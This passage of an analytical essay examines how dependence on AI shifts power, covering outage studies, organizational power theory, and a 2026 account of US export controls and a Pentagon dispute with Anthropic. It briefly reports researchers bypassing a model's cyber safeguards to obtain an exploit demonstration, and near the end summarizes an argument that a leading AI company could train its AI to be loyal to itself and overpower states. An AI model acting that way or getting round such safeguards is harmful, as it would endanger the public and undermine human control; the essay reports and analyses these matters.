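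This is good evidence of sensitivity but little evidence of vulnerability, since an investor who can wait two hours may trade later. Some investors might also have been better off without the trades they missed. Cheng and colleagues do find signs that well-informed trading fell during outages, but the outages ended before investors had to find another way of working. Chong reports that Lin wants to know how investors' habits change as rivals such as Gemini and Claude make them less reliant on a single tool.

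### People who would rather not go without

METR has found it increasingly hard to get volunteers for longer tests. In August 2025 it began a second experiment, which produced data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

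The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

This distortion can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose nine tasks take 10 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI then saves 18 of 110 hours, or 16%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero. Growing dependence on AI can therefore make its benefit look smaller in the kind of experiment that would otherwise measure dependence best.

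METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off, though it thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who feel that way can still work without it, and this group had a median of ten years' experience. Their reluctance shows how much they want the tools, which is only one of Emerson's two components of dependence.

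Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, work for four days without AI models such as ChatGPT. The participants kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. They misjudged how long tasks would take, accepted lower standards in their writing, and abandoned some tasks or put them off until the study ended. Some asked other people for help, and two found this help more useful than the AI's.

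One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She resembles the planner who never learned to build a rota. For someone like her, four days without AI would measure the delay but not how long she would need to learn the skill. Other participants might have adjusted quite well, and one expected that people would discuss their work more with each other if the experiment lasted a year.

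### When several providers fail at once

People now experience AI outages more often. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of US problem reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Ookla counted a day as a serious disruption if a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. These figures count complaints rather than lost work. Ookla also calculated the usual number over the whole period, so a service that gained many users would tend to have more days counted as serious disruptions towards the end.

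Most outages affect one provider, and people can switch to another, so these outages test dependence on a company rather than on AI. Switching was unusually hard on 3 September 2026 because outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for 34 minutes, and a second period of errors followed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, puts Claude's outage at almost three hours and notes that people working with coding agents had lost all three obvious tools. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, also mentions reports of trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage.

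These reports give times and some causes, but they don't measure what anyone lost. They also suggest that a customer with contracts at three providers may not always have three independent alternatives. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to the "compute partners" it affected. Xinhua found no confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, but providers that rent computers in the same building could fail together.

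Nobody has yet observed a withdrawal of all AI at once. When Anthropic withdrew models in June 2026 and when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, people could still use other AI systems. Adding up the losses from single outages would be a poor way to estimate the loss from a total withdrawal, because replacements would be harder to find. One hospital that loses its AI scheduler can hire a planner from elsewhere, but if every hospital lost its scheduler in the same week, they would all compete for the same few planners.

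Some losses, however, would shrink if everyone lost AI at once. Participants in the Korean study felt that going without AI put them at a disadvantage because everyone else was using it. If only one bank lost AI, it might lose customers to faster rivals, but it would keep many of them if its rivals lost AI too. A hospital would benefit much less from other hospitals losing AI, because its own patients would still need the same care.

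## Power from handling an organization's uncertainty

When equipment fails, the people who can repair it may have more power than their rank suggests. Michel Crozier found that maintenance workers had gained this kind of power in France's state tobacco monopoly. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, draws partly on that study. His study and the research that grew out of it help explain why colleagues depend on some people and departments more than on others.

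### Mechanics in a tobacco factory

*Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on Crozier's survey, describes the monopoly's workshops. Each had 60 to 120 production workers, mostly women, and about a dozen maintenance workers. A shop head supervised production, kept the accounts and managed supplies. Everyone had complete job security, and nobody could move between these groups. Rules settled almost everything else. For example, a vacant post went to the volunteer with the most seniority.

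But no rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. If a stoppage lasted less than an hour and a half, the workers on that machine had to make up the lost output. If it lasted longer, the factory might send them to an annexe to do duller work for less pay. Each maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines and answered to the factory's technical engineer. So a production worker with a broken machine depended on one particular maintenance worker, whom the shop head couldn't order to hurry.

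The maintenance workers saw the production workers as their subordinates and often intervened in their work. Only 33% of production workers said that maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly. They were more reluctant to criticize individuals, since 84% said they got on well with their own maintenance worker, while 52% said the same of their colleagues. Machine operators, who dealt with the maintenance workers directly, complained less about slow repairs than workers who were less affected by breakdowns. The operators may have judged the repairs more fairly, but they also had a reason not to complain, because they depended on the maintenance workers.

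Relations between maintenance workers and shop heads were openly hostile. Nearly half of the maintenance workers called the shop heads incompetent. A third of the shop heads said the same of the maintenance workers, and another third refused to answer. Only 17% of shop heads admitted that maintenance workers undermined their authority, and the most contented shop heads were those who had resigned themselves to their role. The maintenance workers drew influence from breakdowns and also from holding the leading posts in the two unions, to which 75% of production workers belonged.

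Crozier argues that when rules make nearly everything predictable, whoever controls one of the few remaining uncertainties has power over the people it affects. The fewer uncertainties there are, the more power each one gives. He mentions low-ranking employees in French public agencies whose opinions could decide important matters just because they happened to hold such a position. Other people resent this power and press for more rules, but the new rules can make the remaining uncertainties more valuable to those who control them.

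Repairing machines didn't always bring power. Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* quotes Rousset, a head of maintenance who helped found an association for people in his job in the early 1930s. He recalled that the head of maintenance was originally a dogsbody, at the beck and call of the manufacturing department. Rousset and his colleagues dealt with breakdowns, as the tobacco workers did, but the tobacco workers may have had more power because they had secure jobs, exclusive charge of their machines, and a boss outside production.

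### Coping, centrality and replaceability

In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, David Hickson recalls learning of Crozier's idea from a textbook footnote before Crozier's book came out. He proposed to colleagues at the University of Alberta that they develop and test it. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) set out the resulting strategic contingencies theory in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. The theory explains the power of departments, whereas earlier work had concentrated on individuals and their rank.

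KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* quotes a definition of a contingency as something that one department needs for its work and that another department's activities affect. The more contingencies a department controls, the more power it has. Three things in combination give a department that control.

**Coping with uncertainty** means making other departments' work more predictable. Engineers do this by repairing breakdowns before they disrupt production, and forecasters do it by warning of a surge in orders.

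A department's **centrality** depends on how many other departments its work connects to (pervasiveness) and how soon the rest of the organization would suffer if that work stopped (immediacy). A payroll office is highly pervasive because it deals with everyone, but its immediacy is low for most of the month.

**Low substitutability** means the organization can't easily get someone else to do the same work. This is close to Emerson's point about alternatives. Lucas (1983), in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*, gives the example of a company's legal department, which is unlikely to be powerful if outside lawyers could do all its work at an acceptable cost.

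A department gains power from handling uncertainty only if it reduces that uncertainty, other departments' work depends on it, and the organization can't easily get the same help elsewhere. A weather forecaster who can predict rain perfectly has little power in a stapler factory, where nobody's work depends on rain. The same forecaster could become important at an ice cream company, unless the company can get equally good forecasts free from a public weather service. A forecaster who does no better than chance leaves everyone facing as much uncertainty as before.

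### How well the theory has held up

Hinings, Hickson and colleagues tested the theory in 1974. According to Lucas, they studied 28 departments, four in each of seven manufacturing firms. Hickson says the team used several methods to collect data and chose small breweries and packaging factories because they all had the same easily understood departments.

Coping with uncertainty was the most important condition for power, followed by immediacy, low substitutability and pervasiveness. But coping alone was not enough, and powerful departments tended to score at least moderately on more than one condition. Immediacy mattered most when the urgent work also reduced uncertainty for others, as a repair does. The study covered only seven firms, so the order of the four conditions could easily differ elsewhere.

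Later results are mixed. Carol Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, tested a modified version of the theory, in which control of strategic contingencies affects how strongly the other conditions relate to power. She found partial support for it in questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities.

Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, object on more basic grounds to explaining departments' power by what pairs of them exchange. They argue that this power comes from how the whole organization divides its work, and their findings support this. A purchasing department can't leave accounting for a better offer, as a participant in an exchange experiment could leave a partner. To know how much power maintenance has, we would also need to know which departments are waiting for what production makes.

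Clegg argues in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that strategic contingencies theory is still open to the kinds of criticism made of earlier contingency theories, including that they neglected power processes. One difficulty is that people with power can help decide which uncertainties matter. A board worried about market share will look to marketing, while a board worried about costs will look to accounting. If most board members came from marketing, marketing's importance may be a result of its power as well as a cause.

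### What earlier computers did to power

Lucas expected the theory to predict that the departments running companies' computers would have great power. He describes a budget department that has just replaced manual work with a computer system. Before the change, its manager could meet a deadline by arranging overtime or hiring temporary staff. Now the manager has to wait for the computing department and hope that its figures are accurate. The new system has created an uncertainty that only the computing department can handle.

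Computing departments also seemed hard to replace, partly because their staff documented systems so badly that newcomers would struggle to take over. An interruption to an online production-scheduling system would hurt a company quickly, though an interruption to a monthly program would be much less urgent.

To test his prediction, Lucas surveyed 136 managers at 40 American factories belonging to three multinational companies, which made containers, electronic equipment and chemicals. The managers rated five departments on scales from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were:

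| Department | Power | Influence on decisions | Difficulty of replacing it | Severity of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.96 | 6.53 |
| Engineering | 5.10 | 4.64 | 5.25 | 5.31 |
| Marketing | 4.71 | 4.95 | 4.55 | 5.06 |
| Accounting | 3.86 | 4.19 | 4.17 | 4.26 |
| Information services | 3.43 | 2.97 | 4.35 | 4.68 |

Information services, the department that ran the computers, came last on both power and influence. Managers thought that it helped them cope with uncertainty and that the company would soon notice if its work stopped. But they saw its work as routine, thought it had relatively few connections with other departments, and ranked it second easiest to replace. Lucas concludes that his predictions about information services failed but that the results supported the general theory.

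The ratings describe what managers believed. Some may never have experienced a long computer failure, and might have rated the computing department very differently after a month without it. Lucas also collected all his data at one time, so the data can't show whether the theory's conditions led to power or whether managers saw departments as important because they were powerful. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that whoever runs an important new technology will dominate the organization.

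Individuals may gain power while a technology is still new. Marlene Burkhardt and Daniel Brass studied the spread of a new computer system through an American federal agency and reported in 1990 that early adopters gained more power than later ones and also became more central in the agency's networks. This is compatible with Lucas's results, because few people know how to use a system at first, and the skill may become ordinary once everyone has learned it.

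### An ice cream company buys a forecaster

Suppose an ice cream company employs four people to forecast next week's sales. Purchasing uses their forecasts to order cream, production to plan shifts, and transport to book refrigerated lorries. The company then hands the forecasting to an AI system rented from a provider. Two employees run the system, and the four forecasters move to other jobs. The new forecasts are better.

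The following scores, which are invented, rate the parties from 0 to 3 on each of the theory's conditions:

| | Coping with uncertainty | Centrality | Difficulty of replacing | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Team that runs it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Former forecasters | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provider | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The AI system gets the highest scores for coping with uncertainty and for centrality because every department plans around its forecasts. It scores only 1 for difficulty of replacement because other companies sell similar systems. It never withholds a forecast, so any leverage its position creates goes to the people who can alter the system or switch it off.

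The team doesn't make the forecasts, but it knows when to distrust them, for example when the data omit a supermarket's half-price promotion. Nobody else in the company understands how the system is set up. The former forecasters could still produce figures by hand, at least until their skills fade, but no department is waiting for those figures. The provider keeps the system running, and only it can fix a fault in the underlying model. Switching to a rival would take the company several months.

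The AI system's scores add up to 7, just behind the team and the provider with 8 each. But the 1974 study found that a high score for coping doesn't make up for low scores elsewhere, so the lowest score in each row is probably a better rough guide than the total. By that measure, the team and the provider have the strongest positions. The team has power over colleagues in purchasing, production and transport, while the provider has power over the whole company, including the team.

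These positions can change without any change in the quality of the forecasts. If the team writes clear instructions and trains three colleagues, its score for difficulty of replacement might fall from 3 to 1. If the provider's rivals go out of business, the provider's score might rise from 2 to 3. A long failure of the system would quickly raise the former forecasters' centrality if they still worked at the organization.

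The company has also traded one uncertainty for another, as Lucas's budget manager did. It knows more about how much ice cream it will sell but less about why its forecasts change. Suppose an update alters how the system treats heatwaves, and the forecast for the same week rises from 52,000 tubs to 56,000. Nobody at the company can tell whether demand has changed or only the software. If only the provider can explain the difference, the company depends on it for that explanation too.

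### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described another source of power, which they called uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusions without the evidence. The people who receive the conclusions can't easily check them, so they have to trust whoever drew them. That person can therefore have a great deal of influence without any formal authority.

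Suppose the ice cream company's AI system predicts sales between 40,000 and 70,000 tubs, with 52,000 as the middle estimate. The two technicians on the team know that managers get angry when shops run out, so they report 60,000. Purchasing orders cream for 60,000 tubs, and by the time the directors see the production plan, nobody mentions a range. By choosing which number to send, the technicians have made a business decision that the company should risk having too much ice cream rather than too little.

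Human forecasters absorb uncertainty too. A production manager who doubted one of the old forecasts could ask the forecaster about it and perhaps learn that it rested on a hunch about the bank holiday weekend. The manager might now ask the AI system for its reasons, and a good answer would supply some of the evidence that the forecast left out. But if the manager can't check the explanation, they have to take it on trust, as they do the forecast.

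The team has the most discretion when the range is wide. If the system could reliably predict sales to within 1,000 tubs, reporting 60,000 would be an obvious distortion, and the team would have little left to decide. More accurate forecasts would not reduce the provider's leverage in the same way, because they would give the company less reason to keep the alternatives it might need if the provider cut it off.

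### Employees who feel stronger with AI

AI might also change the balance of power between employees and their managers. Employees have traditionally relied on managers for advice, information and feedback, and Emerson's theory predicts that managers will have less power over employees who can get these elsewhere. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) tested a version of this idea in two experiments and two surveys.

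In the first experiment, 172 participants from the United States imagined they were consultants advising a new lemonade business. About half received recommendations from an algorithm about things like sugar and colour, while the rest worked alone. Everyone then wrote an argument to persuade their supervisor and answered questions about their own power, such as whether they could get the supervisor to listen. Participants with the algorithm rated their power at an average of 3.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.28 for the others.

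A similar experiment with 165 employees in China produced averages of 3.78 and 3.54, but the reported statistics for the difference are inconsistent. The paper gives an F value of 3.14 and a p-value below 0.001, although that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. Recalculating from the reported averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.014. The difference may be real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

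In the surveys, 218 American employees and 285 people in China answered questions about their actual jobs. In both countries, those who said they depended more on AI also felt somewhat more powerful with their supervisors, and those who felt more powerful said they made suggestions more often. The link between AI dependence and feeling powerful was positive among people whose supervisors coached a lot. Among those whose supervisors coached little, it was negative in the American survey and close to zero in the Chinese one.

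The paper's explanation is that AI can substitute for a coaching boss, because both give guidance and feedback. A boss who offers neither has little for AI to replace. This is plausible, but the surveys can't rule out other explanations. For instance, people who get on well with their supervisors may feel freer to experiment with AI. The surveys also relied entirely on employees' own reports.

A larger problem is that the researchers measured how powerful people felt, not whether any supervisor gave way. Having another source of advice reduces the supervisor's power over the employee. But the questions about getting a supervisor to listen concern the employee's power over the supervisor, which access to AI doesn't necessarily increase. The employee may even lose power if the supervisor can get the same work from the same AI system.

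The experiments also gave only some participants a source of recommendations. Useful advice might make anyone feel more persuasive, whether or not they had come to depend on it, so a short conversation with a well-informed colleague might have had the same effect.

### When expertise becomes cheap

The theory also suggests that AI could leave nobody with much power over an organization. If good demand forecasts become cheap and every company can buy them from several interchangeable suppliers, no particular person has to handle uncertainty about demand anymore. The people who used to forecast demand lose their influence, and no new group gains it. This is possible because power in Emerson's sense has no fixed total.

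Crozier's findings give this objection some support. Experts kept their strong position only as long as nobody could reduce their task to rules. Factories could also try to prevent breakdowns. Chatzis describes how French engineers recommended regular inspections and a logbook of each machine's damage and repairs. At meetings in 1949 and 1950, the engineers compared their factories unfavourably with well-run American firms, which reportedly used about eight in ten of their maintenance staff to prevent breakdowns and the rest to repair them. They believed that even the most advanced French firms had the opposite ratio.

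A mechanic has less power in a factory where machines rarely stop and any competent colleague can read the logbook. The information departments Lucas studied did important work but had little power, because other managers saw the work as routine. AI could likewise make much expert work so dependable that people take it for granted, as they do electricity.

However, routine work, such as supplying electricity, can still be hard to do without. As with printing, whether anyone gains power from cheap expertise depends on how easily the organization can replace its supplier, and a low price doesn't guarantee that the supplier is easy to replace.

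Removing one uncertainty can also make those that remain more important. In the tobacco factories, breakdowns gave the maintenance workers power because rules had already made so much else predictable. If AI gives the ice cream company reliable forecasts, supply plans and delivery schedules, faults in the AI could become one of the few uncertainties left. The company might then depend heavily on the two employees who can tell when a forecast is wrong, even if it rents its forecasts from five interchangeable providers.

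## The leverage of companies and states that control AI

The provider that rents forecasts to the ice cream company could stop supplying them, and a government could order it to stop. Economists studied this kind of leverage in trade between countries long before AI. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller trading partners. In the late 1930s, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending that trade would have harmed Bulgaria far more than Germany.

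Hirschman called this the "influence effect" of trade, which comes from being able to interrupt it. He contrasted it with the "supply effect", in which imports such as oil make a country stronger whether or not anyone depends on that country. A country's influence grows with how much its partner gains from the trade and how hard the trade would be for the partner to replace, which is close to Emerson's definition of dependence. Generous terms can also increase influence. Germany often paid above world prices for Balkan crops, which made other buyers less attractive and gave exporters a reason to lobby their own governments against breaking off trade.

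### Leverage without selling anything

In Hirschman's example, Germany had leverage because it did the buying and selling itself. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can also get leverage from a business that it neither owns nor trades with. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Most international banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium, because the banks they deal with use it too. In 2012, after American pressure, the European Union barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and those banks lost their normal way of making payments abroad.

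Farrell and Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to limit or deny others' access to a network hub. A chokepoint is a supply that many depend on, few control and nobody can easily replace. A state can use one only if it has legal authority over the hub and officials able to exercise it. SWIFT's founders wanted a better way than telex to send payment messages, and the leverage arose without anyone seeking it.

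An AI company can become a hub of this kind when customers in many countries send requests to computers it controls under one country's laws. In June 2026, the US government used its authority over such a company.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

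Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

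The letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they couldn't get from other models. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

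Foreign politicians reacted more to the sudden loss of access than to the security flaw. Nolan (2026) quotes several reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been stripped of access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known about their dependence on American technology "but never really felt" it.

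The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed some American organizations to regain access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, tell the authorities about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and significant computing capacity, though some of this continued existing work.

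### Who could withhold what

The parties to the June episode wanted different things and had very different alternatives:

| Party | What it wanted | What it could withhold | Its alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The best available model | Future payments | Older Claude models and rivals' models |
| Anthropic | To sell its newest models | Access to the models and help with testing them | Selling its older models, or going to court |
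| US government | A fix for the flaw, then the models back on sale | Permission to serve foreign nationals | Other companies' models |
| Foreign governments | Access that another state can't cut off | Contracts and access to their markets | Other American models, or weaker ones from elsewhere |

The US government had the strongest position. It could stop the sales with one letter, and Anthropic had no other government to turn to for permission. But the government also wanted the models to be available again. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw "as soon as possible". This shared interest probably helps explain why the controls lasted less than three weeks.

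The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, but American customers lost access too because the provider couldn't tell the two groups apart. The settlement also made the service worse for customers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Like a nurse whose hospital negotiates with a software company, these users had no part in the talks that changed their service.

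Anthropic's statements give no estimate of how much work customers lost. The loss was probably small for most of them, since Fable 5 had been available to them for only three days. Carns's remark shows that hospitals lost access, but not that any ward had trouble. The same order would have done far more harm to a hospital that had built its rota around one model for five years.

Fable 5 was therefore a weak chokepoint, because customers could replace it. American AI companies as a group are a larger one. A British hospital that dislikes Anthropic's terms can switch to OpenAI, Google or xAI, but all four companies are American, so switching would not protect it from a US order that covered them all. Anthropic wrote that applying the standard behind the June order to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

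### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, another part of the same government. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude couldn't carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

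The military had few alternatives to Claude at the time. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) describes it as the only frontier model on classified networks. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the raid had involved its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, describes the leadership's shock at finding itself "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Unlike the young man in Emerson's example, who discovered that someone depended on him, the Pentagon discovered its own dependence and set out to end it.

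On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threats do contradict each other as descriptions of Claude, but both serve to reduce Anthropic's leverage. Replacing Claude would make the Pentagon less dependent on Anthropic, and compelling its supply would prevent Anthropic from withholding it.

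Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally issued the label, which comes from laws meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Amodei said no American company had received it before.

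### A supplier that couldn't switch off its product

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The company also couldn't see what people asked the model. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

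Anthropic therefore had less leverage than the Pentagon feared. It couldn't interrupt an operation, but it could refuse to change the contract or supply later models, and that refusal would matter more as the deployed models became outdated. The hospital in the earlier examples is more exposed than the Pentagon because its scheduler runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can stop it at any time.

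The Pentagon also protected itself during the dispute. Trump declared that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology, but in the same post he gave departments six months to phase it out and threatened criminal consequences if the company didn't help. This kept the Pentagon's disagreement point (what it had without a deal) high, since its staff could still use Claude during the dispute. Anthropic began to lose federal customers the same day. A hospital whose supplier suspended service immediately would have a low disagreement point, because it would have to negotiate without the service.

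Barring thousands of contractors from dealing with a company, even on work unrelated to the military, inflicts damage, whereas ending a contract only withholds a benefit. Molm found that people rarely punish partners by inflicting damage, partly because they fear retaliation, but Anthropic could do little to retaliate except sue. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department could choose its own supplier but that these wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

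### Seven months to replace Claude

Forecasts of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely. Defense One's sources expected the Pentagon to lack a comparable tool on classified networks for at least three months, and possibly a year or more. Air Force Times (2026) quotes a contractor's estimate of 12 to 18 months just to certify a replacement system. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called changing the model itself simple. It was harder to change what people had built around the model. Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that its developers had made with Claude, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software.

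Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Like Hirschman's exporters, these people depended on the relationship for their own work, so they had a reason to resist their leaders' decision to end it. Several of them thought Claude was better than the replacements, but their reluctance doesn't prove that the replacements were inadequate.

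By 11 September, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was about seven months after the formal label and about a month after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline. OpenAI, Google and xAI had meanwhile expanded their military work.

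Those seven months give only a rough idea of the Pentagon's vulnerability to losing Claude, because nobody has published a comparison of how well the new systems do the same work. The Pentagon also had advantages that few customers share: a large budget, three competitors eager for its business, and a supplier that kept supplying it while it looked for replacements.

Lin's ruling covered a label under one law, but a second label under another law remained in force. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic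 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The same court had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing how the military "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The military's dependence on AI in general had become a reason to let it drop a particular provider, so greater dependence on a technology doesn't necessarily strengthen every company that sells it.

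However, the government did not act as a single party. The day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports in the court record. By late June, DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to the model's successor. An intelligence agency that wants to use a model to find weaknesses in software may depend on the provider much more than the officials who decide whether to ban it do.

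### When a state needs AI to defend itself against AI

These disputes involved a company with close competitors. A week before the export order, Cotra (2026) asked in *Could a company overpower nations?* what would happen if one company had a large lead.

Ajeya Cotra argues by analogy with police, who need cars to catch criminals who drive cars. AI can now find many vulnerabilities in important software, so developers need AI to find and repair them fast enough. If AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors may need it too. If other countries' armed forces rely on AI, a state will need AI to defend itself. A hospital that depends on AI to plan its rotas could, with some difficulty, go back to planning them by hand, but a state can't restore an older form of defence by giving up AI, because its enemies would still have theirs.

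In June 2026, several companies could supply what a state needed. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other. She expects this to change if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, because a lead of a few months would then represent much more progress.

Suppose, for example, that two companies each improve their AI by 1 point a month and the leader is three months ahead, a gap of 3 points. Once a company's AI is capable enough to do most of the research, the company's progress rises to 10 points a month. The leader reaches that level first and gains 30 points in the three months before its rival gets there. The rival then improves just as fast but stays 30 points behind, a gap ten times as large as before, although the lead is still three months.

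If one company's AI pulled far enough ahead, Cotra argues, no other AI could defend people against it, and a state might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude. The company could then gain power by selling its AI to the police and armed forces after training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, or by keeping its best systems to itself and using them to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

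A company gains leverage in the sense used here only by selling its AI to the state, because the state would then depend on something the company could withhold or turn against it. A company that kept its best AI for itself and built weapons would have power over the state through its ability to harm it. Emerson counts this as dependence too, since a threatened state depends on the company's restraint, but the state could not reduce it by finding a second supplier of office software.

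The argument depends on how much AI speeds up research and on whether rivals stay behind. Other companies might copy the leader's methods or hire its staff, and a state might act before the lead becomes decisive. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay after the June order, thought governments would more likely nationalize AI companies, partly or fully, or take control of what their models do and when they are released. The events of 2026 give this objection some support, because a government used a single letter to cut off all customers' access to a leading company's newest models within hours. But that company had only a small lead, and Cotra worries that a government might realize its dependence only after it could no longer safely issue such a letter.

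### Rivals, customers and chips

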